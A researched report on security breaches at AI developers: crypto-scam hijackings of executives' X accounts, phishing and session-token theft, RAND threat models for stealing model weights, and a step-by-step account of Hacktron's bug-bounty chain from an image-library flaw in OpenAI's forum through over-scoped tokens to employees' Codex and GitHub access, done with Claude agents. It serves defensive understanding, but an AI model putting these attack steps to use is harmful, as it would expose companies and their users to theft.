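# Account takeovers and security breaches at frontier AI developers

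## What do attackers want from an AI company?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people in the field call them labs. Since 2023, outsiders have broken into various accounts and systems connected to these companies. Fraudsters took over OpenAI executives' social media accounts and used them to advertise fake cryptocurrency. A hacker got into the online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. In 2026, the security company Hacktron gained access to OpenAI's private code, and the AI startup Cathedral gained access to personnel and sales records at Anthropic. Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI, and Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic.

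An account takeover means gaining control of another person's account by any means. Exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation without permission. Either can happen without the other, as when a hijacker copies nothing or an employee copies files without hijacking an account, so readers can't tell from the word "hacked" in a headline what the intruder got. This matters because some of the things an AI company holds are worth much more than others.

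### What is worth taking

A well-known person's audience is the easiest of these things to turn into money. A fraudster who controls an executive's X account can direct followers who trust that executive to a worthless cryptocurrency or a fake website, without needing anything from inside the company. BeyondMachines, a security news site, counted four hijackings of OpenAI-related accounts starting in June 2023.

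Customer data ranges from contact details to whole conversations. Even a list of names and email addresses is useful for phishing, which means deceiving someone into giving up a password, a login code or access, usually through a false message or website. After an incident at a supplier exposed such details, OpenAI told customers to watch for credible-looking false messages, in a notice reposted as *Open AI Third-party security incident*. Conversations are more sensitive. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three Hacktron researchers, says in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that his team could have read whatever the affected users had typed to ChatGPT, including "all the personal stuff or the private stuff". A blackmailer could use that, and so could an intelligence service interested in a particular user.

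Internal messages and plans would interest rivals and states more than fraudsters. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A competitor bidding for the same researchers would want the salary data. A foreign intelligence service would learn who works on what, and perhaps whom to approach. Hackers also look for AI companies' client lists and sources of training data, according to Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

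Source code and training methods are worth even more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival or a state that steals a method can therefore make up for some of the chips it lacks. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who stole it before its inventors published it would not have had a finished model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A training method is of little direct use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but the thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

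Labs also hold models that they have not released, or that they release only to vetted users. In cybersecurity, these can be versions of public models that refuse fewer requests. Hackread, a security news site, reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was opening its cyber programme to thousands of verified experts. CBS News reports that Hacktron's aim was to earn access to one of OpenAI's less restricted models. Hacktron did this openly, but a criminal could try to take over an approved user's account. The AI company would still be running the model on its own machines, though, and could cut off the account once it noticed.

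A company can't switch off a stolen copy of its model. During training, a large cluster of computers adjusts a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files gets the result of the whole training run. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes, which fits on a few portable drives. Besides the files, a thief needs only hardware to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the files themselves. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The field moves fast and the 2024 prices are old, but making a model costs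 so much more than running a copy that the exact figures hardly matter.

Anyone who holds stolen weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. That makes weights attractive to states, criminals with enough hardware, and any competitor willing to take the legal risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which can be used at once, from methods, which let a thief build one model after another. A government with large data centres and good engineers might prefer the methods, while a group that wants one strong model quickly would want the weights.

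Insiders who misuse their legitimate access can go after any of these assets without first having to break in. The 32 specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. States stand out for their resources. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. RAND also lists 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to bribery and armed break-ins. Its five security levels range from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states.

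### How a login works, and where it fails

Several of the known intrusions began with a login or the data a login leaves behind, and few began near the model weights. A typical login to a company service has four steps, and attackers can exploit each one.

1. The user enters a password. An attacker can get it by phishing, by guessing it with software, or by finding it in data that leaked from somewhere else.

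2. The service asks for a second proof, such as a code or a tap on a phone notification. This is multi-factor authentication. A false website can ask for the code along with the password and pass both to the real site within seconds. NHI Management Group, an industry group, lists further ways round: sending approval requests until the tired user accepts one, persuading the help desk to reset the login, and abusing a weak account-recovery process.

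3. The service issues a session token, a piece of data that proves the user has already logged in, and the browser usually keeps it in a cookie. Without it, the user would have to log in again for every page. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rests the continuity of a session on possession of this secret. Whoever copies a valid one can therefore often act as the user without knowing the password or holding the phone.

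4. The login opens other services. Under single sign-on (SSO), one login serves for several of them. A connected app is an outside service, such as email, Slack or GitHub (where programmers store and edit code), that the user has allowed another product to read or act in. An attacker who gets this far inherits whatever the user has connected.

Theft at the third step can be hard to notice. In May 2026 Hackread reported on a software package for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that developers were downloading 27,000 times a week. The package worked as advertised but also sent its users' login tokens to an attacker's server. The Hacker News quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, who found that it had done this at every use for a month. Developers would not have found the malicious code by reading the public copy of the package's code, which was clean.

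Codex also illustrates the fourth step. A developer who wants it to work on code in GitHub first approves the connection, and GitHub then issues tokens that let Codex act on the developer's behalf, as *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, from the security company BeyondTrust, explains. These tokens are short-lived and limited in scope, which is good practice. BeyondTrust's researchers nonetheless found a flaw in Codex that could have exposed the tokens, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection* (2026) reports. BeyondTrust sells identity security and has a commercial interest in such findings, but we do not have to rely on its word for how the mechanism works.

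A strong second proof of identity protects the login but does little for the tokens issued after it. Logging out may not undo the damage either. NIST warns that an app's access token can stay valid long after the user has left, and that under single sign-on each service runs its own session, so ending one leaves the others open. To limit this risk, NIST requires sessions to expire, and newer techniques tie a token to a secret on the user's device, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. The problem is not limited to AI companies. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST guide for US agencies, traces recent incidents at major cloud providers to attackers who stole, altered or forged these kinds of credentials.

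### Three layers that news reports merge

An executive's personal account on X belongs to the outermost layer. X runs the account, and the lab may have no control over its settings. Hijackers can post from it and read its private messages, but the login does not give them access to the lab's own systems.

A deeper layer is the corporate identity, the work login that opens email, chat, documents, code and business software. Hacktron got into this layer through the accounts of OpenAI employees and their connected apps, while Cathedral got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from others. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and no source code or model weights.

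The weights should sit on restricted systems behind this layer. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require read access to the full weight files. A company can let staff and customers query a model through a narrow interface that returns answers but never the files, so that an ordinary employee's login gives no way to copy the weights. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly each lab does this.

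In the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum, the intruder took details about the design of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). This account relies on anonymous sources of the New York Times, so it is not an independent finding.

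Hacktron, a small company, got into OpenAI within days. CBS News reasoned that an enemy state could probably do the same, and raised this as a danger to the weights. It is reasonable to think a state could get in, but reaching the weights would also require moving from the corporate layer to the restricted one, which Hacktron did not attempt. Access to the corporate layer would still help an attacker. Someone who can read a company's code and chat can learn which engineers have access to the weights and write to them from a colleague's account. When RAND's experts scored attacks, they counted one as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained.

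Training methods cannot be confined to a company's most secure systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that they exist in code on developers' machines, in documents, in chat and in people's heads, and that some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A company can therefore suffer a large loss even when it truthfully reports that intruders reached internal messages but no weights.

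### Why the best documented break-ins came from people who reported them

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers to find and report security flaws under agreed rules. OpenAI started one in April 2023. It paid from $200 per confirmed flaw, Fortune (2023) reported, and up to $20,000 for the most serious. ITPro later reported that the maximum had increased fivefold. In March 2026 OpenAI added a second programme for ways of abusing its products that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, and a separate, invitation-only part pays for general methods of defeating Claude's safety protections.

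The rules separate this work from crime. OpenAI promises "safe harbor", or protection, to researchers who follow its policy. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a third-party summary of the original rules, the main duties are to test only the listed systems, stop and report on finding other people's data, delete all copies, and make no threats. Hacktron says it stopped once it had proved its access and did not study or download the source code. OpenAI fixed its side within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. Hacktron had entered employees' accounts, although the rules in BestHub's summary limited testers to their own accounts unless OpenAI agreed otherwise. OpenAI may have since changed that rule or chosen not to enforce it. TechRadar, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic, by contrast, accused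 the startup Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

Bounty cases are well documented because the intruder wants credit and the company has to respond. Thieves publish nothing, and companies may stay silent too. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. The public record therefore overrepresents intruders who stopped on purpose. Hacktron showed how far a small team could get in a few days, but a thief would not necessarily have had to stop there. The record is even thinner for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of high-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

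## How were AI executives' accounts taken over?

Between June 2023 and December 2024, fraudsters took over at least five X (formerly Twitter) accounts belonging to OpenAI, its staff or Anthropic, and used them to advertise cryptocurrency. Neither company appears to have publicly explained how the attackers got in. The best evidence on method comes from a series of similar takeovers in late 2024, in which account holders gave their logins to someone who emailed them posing as X.

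### From Mira Murati to Anthropic

The fraud began before the takeovers of executives' accounts. In March 2023, fraudsters were sending emails that offered a nonexistent OpenAI token, according to Tenable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 Used as Lure in Phishing Email, Twitter Scams*. The emails got the day of the week wrong. Other fraudsters had hijacked ordinary Twitter accounts and given them OpenAI's name and picture, but neither group had an account that OpenAI's followers already trusted.

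On 1 June 2023, hijackers took over the Twitter account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. At about 6:03 p.m. Pacific time, the account began promoting a coin called "$OPENAI", supposedly "driven by artificial intelligence-based language models". The hijackers deleted the posts and put them up again minutes later with slightly different wording. VentureBeat reported that the posts were live for more than 45 minutes, while *Hacked Twitter Account of OpenAI CTO Promotes Crypto Scam* (Shome, 2023) put it at an hour. Murati had about 126,200 followers. By Shome's figures, the post drew 79,600 views and 83 retweets, and no victim had come forward by the next day. The view count is a poor guide to losses because several well-known accounts were drawing attention to the post and calling it a scam while it was up.

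A year later, in June 2024, hijackers took over the account of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 September 2024 they took over the account of Jason Wei, a researcher there, and again announced a token called $OPENAI. These dates come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024). Firstpost's *Crypto scammers hack OpenAI's account on X* (2024) dates Wei's takeover to June as well, but Bloomberg's date is more likely to be right because its article was written the day after the takeover. Neither article reports how many views the posts on Pachocki's and Wei's accounts received, how long they stayed online or how much money the hijackers made.

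On the Monday after Wei's takeover, at around 7 p.m. in New York, hijackers promoted the same token on @OpenAINewsroom, the company's press account. According to Futurism, the post promised that "all OpenAI users" could claim a share and that holders would get access to future beta programmes. The hijackers misspelt the token's name as "$OPEANAI". Some users could still see the posts about an hour later. According to heise online's *Again*, OpenAI had apparently opened the account only that June, and it had some 54,000 followers, compared with more than three million for the main OpenAI account. Nobody has published a figure for the money lost. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it knew of the problem and was looking into it.

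That same morning, a member of OpenAI's security staff had posted an internal memo about a recent rise in account takeovers involving employees, with a guide to securing their accounts. Bloomberg attributes this to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, though the people running the press account had only a few hours to act on the memo. The reported rise also suggests that there were more cases in 2024 than Pachocki's and Wei's, but Bloomberg gives no number. BeyondMachines counts four cases, while heise online cites a count of five by the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph, four of them involving the $OPENAI token.

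An attacker took over Anthropic's official account on 17 December 2024. The company reported the takeover on its status page, and the monitoring site IsDown kept the entries in *Outage in Anthropic* (2024). At 4:04 p.m. by the page's clock, Anthropic reported an unauthorised post, which had already been removed. At 4:43 it reported a second one and was still trying to regain access. It had the account back by 5:08. At 9:16 it announced that it had "identified and addressed the root cause", without saying what the cause was, and that the incident had affected no Anthropic systems or services. The attacker therefore kept access for at least 39 minutes after the first post was removed, since deleting a post does not log out the person who wrote it.

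The hijackers advertised CLAUDE, a supposedly official token named after Anthropic's model, and VENTI, an existing token linked to a chatbot that posts on X. Shahid (2024), in *Anthropic's X Account Hacked As Scammers Promote Fake 'CLAUDE' Token*, reports that the CLAUDE post stayed up for about 30 minutes and brought in around $100,000. Vasileva (2024), in *Anthropic X account was compromised to promote a crypto AI agent*, reports that the VENTI post stayed up for 11 minutes and brought in the same sum.

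The $100,000 figure comes only from the cryptocurrency press and should be treated with some caution. Anyone with the right wallet addresses could check it against the public record of token sales, but neither article names the wallets or the person who added up the transactions. Shahid also wrote that Anthropic had made no public statement, although the status page already carried several. Vasileva blames VENTI's creators for inflating its price, then a few lines later describes the promotion as an attack on their project.

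The published figures for the five cases are thin. A dash marks a figure that none of these outlets gives.

| Account | Date | Time online | Views | Reported proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | 1 June 2023 | 45 minutes to an hour | 79,600 | — |
| Jakub Pachocki | June 2024 | — | — | — |
| Jason Wei | 22 September 2024 | — | — | — |
| OpenAI Newsroom | 23 September 2024 | About an hour or more | — | — |
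| Anthropic | 17 December 2024 | About 30 minutes (CLAUDE), 11 minutes (VENTI) | — | About $100,000 (cryptocurrency press only) |

### How the fraud makes money

A cryptocurrency token is an entry in a public ledger called a blockchain. Anyone can create one and give it any name. Owners manage their tokens with a wallet, a program that holds their secret keys and approves transactions. The thieves who used Murati's account and the Newsroom account were after what was already in people's wallets, so their fraud didn't require a real token.

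The scam post announces an "airdrop", a free handout of new tokens. Real cryptocurrency projects use airdrops to attract users, so the offer looks more plausible to people who own cryptocurrency than to people who don't. The post links to a copy of OpenAI's website. In Murati's case, the copy had the same layout and design as the original, and Shome found hardly any difference apart from the prompts to connect a wallet. The copy in the Newsroom case had a telltale address, with "token" in front of OpenAI's name, and a large button marked "CLAIM $OPENAI".

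Pressing the button opens a menu for connecting a wallet. The site then asks the visitor to sign a request, which is how a wallet owner approves a transaction. Visitors think they are accepting free tokens, but the signature allows a program behind the site to move their existing tokens out, and there is no bank that can reverse the transfer. Beosin, a blockchain security firm, concluded that Murati's hijackers had used a ready-made kit of this kind, which could take both tokens and NFTs (digital collectibles).

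The hijackers also turned off replies on both Murati's post and the Newsroom's. The first replies to such a post would normally warn that it was a scam. With replies off, people could post warnings only from their own accounts, where their followers would see them but readers of the false post might not. The fraud can also continue after the post is removed. According to heise online, the copied site in the Newsroom case was still online after the post was gone, although by then visitors saw a phishing warning first.

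In the Anthropic case, by contrast, people could actually buy the advertised token, CLAUDE. According to Shahid, the hijackers bought 10% of the supply through several wallets, advertised it from Anthropic's account, and sold quickly once buyers had pushed up the price, a scheme traders call a rug pull. Buyers got the token they meant to buy, but its price collapsed within minutes. This kind of theft doesn't need a copied website, which a browser could flag, and half an hour on a trusted account is long enough to carry it out.

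The sums are modest for cybercrime but good pay for a short job. The late-2024 series brought in about $500,000 from more than 15 accounts, an average of $33,000 or less per account. Some takeovers bring in much more. Thieves made over $700,000 through McDonald's Instagram account, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI's Newsroom X account breached by crypto scammers* (2024). At such rates, even a months-old press account with 54,000 followers is worth taking over.

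### How the attackers got in

Two explanations have circulated for the takeover of Murati's account. The first is a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to the criminal's SIM card, and so receives the victim's login codes by text message. Shome mentions that people suspected this but says nothing confirmed it. VentureBeat noted that Twitter had recently restricted text-message codes to paying subscribers, and that Murati's blue checkmark showed she was one. So she could have been using text codes, but no one has established that she was.

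Attackers have used phone numbers to get into important accounts. IAPP's *SEC's X account hack raises social media security concerns* (2024) reports that in January 2024 someone gained access to the number linked to the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and took over the account. In October of that year, US authorities arrested Eric Council Jr., a 25-year-old from Alabama. *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (McGrath, 2024) adds that, according to the authorities, he was paid in Bitcoin.

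The other explanation is a phishing scheme by a group known as Pink Drainer, which posed as reporters from the cryptocurrency outlets Cointelegraph and Decrypt, asked targets for an interview, and then told them they had to pass an identity check. This would fit an executive who often gets interview requests. SC Media's *Nearly $3M in crypto stolen in new Pink Drainer phishing attacks* lists Murati among the targets, based on research by ScamSniffer, a company that tracks such thefts. But HKCERT's *Hackers steal $3 million by impersonating crypto news journalists*, which draws on the same research, says only that the recent targets "are believed to include" her. There is no named suspect for the takeovers of the Pachocki, Wei and Newsroom accounts.

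The method is much clearer for the late-2024 series because of the work of ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency through public ledgers. On 24 December 2024 he posted that one attacker had taken over more than 15 X accounts within a month and stolen about $500,000. ForkLog's *Hacker Profits $500,000 from X Account Crypto Scam* (2024) reproduces his posts. Two of the five victims he named are connected to AI: Cursor, an AI coding tool, and Alex Blania, co-founder of World (formerly Worldcoin). The others were the streaming site Kick, a social app called The Arena, and a joke cryptocurrency called Brett.

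The victims received an email that looked like a copyright complaint from X. It pressed them to act fast and linked to a fake page, where they tried to reset their password and two-factor authentication. The attacker then logged out every other session, changed the security settings and posted an advertisement for a new token, according to Dolor (2024), in *Hacker Hijacks 15 Accounts on X, Launches Memecoin Scams and Steals $500,000*. The real owner was locked out and couldn't delete anything.

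ZachXBT tied the cases together through the blockchain addresses that had created the scam tokens. The attacker had moved money back and forth between the Solana and Ethereum blockchains to hide where it came from. The addresses are fairly strong evidence, since whoever controls one holds its secret key, and other investigators can follow the same records. Another case soon supported the link. On 26 December a hijacker advertised a token from the account of Yat Siu, head of the games and blockchain company Animoca Brands, and ZachXBT traced it to the same address, ForkLog reported.

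Anthropic may have been one of the 15, but the evidence is weak. Its account was hijacked in the same month and for the same kind of fraud, but several groups were running that fraud at the time. The Block's *String of X hijacks continues as hackers access accounts* lists Anthropic among the hijackings of those weeks, alongside the musicians Drake and Wiz Khalifa. ZachXBT's public list names only five accounts, and Anthropic's is not one of them.

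The phishing emails continued in early 2025, when the security company SentinelOne described a campaign against politicians, journalists, an X employee and "large technology organizations", which it did not name. Some emails warned of a new login, and others alleged a copyright violation. Some links began with a genuine Google address, which helped them get past email filters, and then redirected the reader to a fake page. SentinelOne linked the campaign to the mid-2024 hijacking of Linus Tech Tips, a technology channel with about 1.8 million followers on X. It also cautioned that the attacker may not have relied only on phishing to take over accounts.

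People who want a lab's secrets have targeted staff email instead of social media accounts, whose followers are less useful to them. In 2024 a suspected China-based group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user with a support problem and emailed OpenAI employees. The attachments carried malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024). OpenAI says the attempt failed, but its statement is the only evidence of that. Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts in 2026 without using email phishing or X.

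### Careless companies or an exposed platform?

BeyondMachines saw the series of OpenAI hijackings as a sign of "fairly lax security discipline" and advised customers to bear it in mind. The criticism has some merit. OpenAI had more than a year's warning after Murati's account was hijacked, the later hijackers used the same fake token, and the press account was hijacked the day after Wei's.

Plenty of organisations that take security seriously have lost accounts in the same way, though. Besides the SEC, the victims include the Nasdaq stock exchange and even cybersecurity firms, according to The Record's *'Yes, this is real'*. In 2020 hijackers posted a Bitcoin scam from the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. OpenAI was also an unusually good target because it was famous and its users expected sudden launches, so an OpenAI token was easier to believe in than one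 from a bank. A company that attracts more attempts will lose more accounts even if its staff are no more careless than anyone else's. Nobody has published how many attempts failed, which one would need to know to separate the effect of carelessness from that of popularity.

The hijackings of Murati's, Pachocki's and Wei's personal accounts are weak evidence about how OpenAI protects anything else. But OpenAI and Anthropic controlled who could post from the Newsroom account and @AnthropicAI, and how those people logged in. Weak discipline is therefore a fairer criticism of the companies in these cases, unless X or a phone company was at fault. Shahid quotes an X user who mocked Anthropic for having "no 2FA", but offers no evidence that this was true. ZachXBT's cases show that an account with two-factor authentication can still be taken over if its owner resets it on a fake page. For important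 accounts, he recommends physical security keys, which, like passkeys, prevent a fake site from collecting the login.

The reports on these takeovers don't mention whether the hijackers read the accounts' private messages. A hijacker who advertises a fake coin from a famous account reveals the takeover at once and usually loses the account within an hour or so. An intruder who only wanted to read the messages would have no reason to post, so the takeover would be much less likely to reach the press.

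## How did a forum login lead to OpenAI's internal code?

On 23 July 2026, Hacktron's three researchers found a flaw in the public forum where OpenAI's customers discuss its products. By 25 July they could read OpenAI's private code through an employee's account. They posted no advertisements from the accounts they entered, and OpenAI may not have noticed them before they reported themselves. The research was part of a wider campaign. Hacktron's report, quoted in TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, says the shopping platform Shopify is the only target Hacktron knows of that detected the campaign.

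The researchers copied tokens belonging to people who had already logged in properly, so no employee had to fall for a fake page, and the physical security keys that help against phishing would have made no difference. Hacktron published its account on 18 September. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and its article, which Mint republished as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, adds details from people who know OpenAI's systems.

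### From a picture to the forum's server

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, forum software from a company of the same name, which also hosts the server. Users can upload pictures to the forum. When Discourse's own checker can't read a picture's format, Discourse passes the file to a conversion program. For the HEIC and HEIF formats, which many phones use for photos, that program uses a free library called libheif. The forum was therefore running code from several groups of programmers on files that any stranger could upload.

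The forum's version of libheif had a memory flaw. A specially made picture could cause it to write data outside the memory it had reserved, and a skilled attacker can use an error like that to run commands on the server, which is known as remote code execution. According to 李's Chinese-language article *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, Discourse rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 in an advisory of 28 July.

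Hacktron had access to a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted security practitioners. The model helped find the flaw but failed over several sessions to produce a reliable attack. 李 reports that it struggled when a standard defence that shuffles the layout of a program's memory was switched on. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, on the evening of 23 July according to Mint, or on the 24th according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. The researchers ran an agent on the new model in a loop against their own copy of Discourse. It had a working attack in about three hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*, and early on 25 July the team used the attack on the real forum.

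Opus 5 had a head start over Opus 4.8, so this was not a clean test of the two models, even though the same people were working on the same flaw a day or so apart. Opus 4.8 had already helped find the flaw, and the researchers had spent several sessions learning what didn't work. To measure the difference between the models, someone would have to start both from the same point and run each several times, and the published accounts describe no such test.

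### A forum token that also opened ChatGPT

Hacktron controlled the forum's server, so it could access everything stored there, including users' sign-in tokens. These included tokens that OpenAI had issued, because people can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Mint reports that, to the researchers' surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, so anyone who had one could open its owner's account there.

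The most serious fault in the chain was OpenAI's rather than Discourse's. Hacktron describes it as a separate problem in OpenAI's single sign-on. OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw, as The Hacker News noted, so outsiders don't know exactly how it worked. OpenAI says it revoked the affected tokens and sessions and "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens", which implies that the tokens had carried more permissions than the forum needed.

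A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an OpenAI engineer called Dana logs in to the forum to answer a customer's question. The forum has to know that she is Dana, and perhaps her email address. It has no reason to open her ChatGPT account. OpenAI could give the forum either of two tokens:

| | Wide token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose token it is | Dana's | Dana's |
| Where it is valid | Forum, ChatGPT and Codex | Forum only |
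| A thief presents it to the forum | Accepted | Accepted |
| A thief presents it to ChatGPT | Accepted | Refused |

Login standards include a field, usually called the audience, that names the service a token is meant for. It only works if every service checks it. If Dana's token names the forum but ChatGPT doesn't check the field, the thief can still use the token to get into ChatGPT.

With the narrow token, a thief on the forum's server could still pose as Dana on the forum, read her private messages there and give customers bad advice in her name. That would embarrass OpenAI, but the thief could not use the token to enter her ChatGPT account and reach Codex or the code behind it. The thief could still, for example, replace the forum's login button with a link to a fake OpenAI page, but Dana would have to fall for it, and a passkey would protect her.

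The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each person, program or token should have only the access its task needs. The rule matters most when a token leaves the company that issued it. OpenAI can guard ChatGPT's servers, but the forum's copy of Dana's token sits on a server run by Discourse. As long as that token also gave access to ChatGPT, the safety of her account depended on how well Discourse handled photos. A support forum would not normally get the same protection as a company's main product, and it wouldn't need that protection if its tokens gave access only to what the forum uses.

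The fault exposed customers as well as staff. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes, says that it potentially affected everyone who had logged in to the forum, which could be a large number of accounts. CBS News says that the researchers could enter the accounts of "a subset" of forum users. Neither gives a figure. The coverage also does not say how long forum tokens had worked on ChatGPT before July, or whether anyone else had noticed the fault.

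### From one account to many systems

Bradbury describes access to one OpenAI employee's account, while The Hacker News describes access to several. The two reports are compatible, since according to The Indian Express, the team got into several employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and used one of them to go further, because its owner had connected Codex to OpenAI's private area on GitHub.

Suppose Dana has connected Codex to GitHub in the same way. Codex can't distinguish Dana from someone with a copy of her token. An intruder in her account can therefore use the connection without her GitHub password and without passing GitHub's login check, because Dana passed it when she set up the connection. Hacktron typed its instructions into the chatbot, which carried them out with the employee's permissions.

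Besides GitHub, 李 lists Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive as services that people connect to their AI accounts, and argues that an AI account has become a hub for permissions that used to be spread over separate logins. Email was already such a hub for companies, since anyone who controls a mailbox can use it to reset other passwords. But password resets leave traces, and an intruder has to do them one service at a time. An AI assistant with connected apps already has access to those apps and can search them on request, so an intruder who doesn't know where a company keeps its plans can ask the assistant to find them.

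Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, told CBS News that the team could also have gone into the other apps, including email and Slack, and some of the employees had connected their internal OpenAI email. No report says that the team opened any of these apps. How much an intruder could have read depends on what each employee had connected and what permissions each connection carried, which could range from reading one project's code to reading everything the employee could see.

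### What Hacktron reached in the code

The employee's connection led to OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that stores the code for many projects and a record of every change. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that it contains the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient.

A later Reuters investigation, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, explains why one employee's account could give access to so much. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it kept most of its code in the monorepo, and that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

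OpenAI's account is milder. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo lacks some of its code and critical details of its models. Outsiders can't check either version, and OpenAI has an interest in playing down what an intruder could have seen. The Journal's sources don't think the monorepo holds model weights, and OpenAI agrees. This is plausible because code repositories are poorly suited to files as large as a frontier model's weights.

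To prove its access, Hacktron used the employee's Codex account to file a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if someone with authority accepts it. It would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for "proof of concept") to a documentation file, with links to the X accounts of Pedhapati and his colleague Harsh Jaiswal. Nobody accepted it. The request showed that an intruder could propose changes under an employee's name. Hacktron made no attempt to disguise the change or get it past a reviewer, so the request did not show whether an intruder could get harmful code into OpenAI's products.

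It is less clear how much the team read. Hacktron says it did not read or download private source code. OpenAI says its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (information about files, such as their names and the dates of changes). The two statements do not quite match, but Codex may have made some of those reads itself, because it has to look at a repository before it can suggest a change. Neither side has said whether it did.

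Hacktron and OpenAI would also both like the number to be small, Hacktron because it wants people to see it as a careful researcher, and OpenAI because it wants to reassure customers and investors. GitHub's access records could show the actual number, but the coverage doesn't mention any outsider examining them. OpenAI's published finding also covers only GitHub, and the reports contain no similar finding about the employees' ChatGPT conversations, email or Slack messages.

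### Three people, three days

The whole chain, from the first look at the flaw to the pull request, took less than 72 hours. Pedhapati told CBS News that it would have taken him two to three months without AI. That is his own untested estimate, and it compares one man working alone with a team of three plus Claude. Hacktron also sells security tools and benefits from attention to what AI can do in expert hands. Even so, the time saved looks large. Hacktron reported that the human work on OpenAI and Discourse took "just a few hours", with agents doing the rest over a few days.

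According to TechRadar, the less than $3,000 that Hacktron spent on AI models covered two months of research on the same image flaw at several companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta. OpenAI's share must have been smaller. A widely repeated claim, made in a social media post that The Indian Express reproduces, wrongly gives the full sum as the cost of hacking OpenAI in two days. The sum also leaves out the researchers' time, which would normally be the larger expense.

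Pedhapati has played down his team's strength, telling the Journal that they were "just three guys with Claude and Codex subscriptions" and probably weaker than China's state hackers. But they were not typical subscribers. They had the version of Claude for vetted practitioners, and Pedhapati says they had previously hacked Apple, Google, Facebook, Discord and Microsoft Teams. They did not use Claude Mythos, which CNA describes as a more capable Anthropic model open only to a small group of vetted organisations.

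The researchers also used OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extensively after the first stage, according to a Guardian report that The Indian Express cites. Headlines about Claude hacking OpenAI omit this. Claude's best documented contribution was turning the memory flaw into a working attack. The next step seems to have needed much less ingenuity, because OpenAI's systems accepted the forum's tokens. An intruder who entered the forum's server another way, such as with a stolen administrator password, might have reached the same employee accounts without an advanced AI model.

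### The fix, the bounty and OpenAI's reservation

Hacktron reported its findings on 25 July, and Discourse fixed its flaw the same day. According to 李, Discourse also strengthened the isolation around its image processing, so a similar flaw in future should give an attacker less control of the server. OpenAI fixed the problem on its side about 14 hours after the first report. It limited what new tokens could access and revoked the affected ones, so any copies of those should have stopped working.

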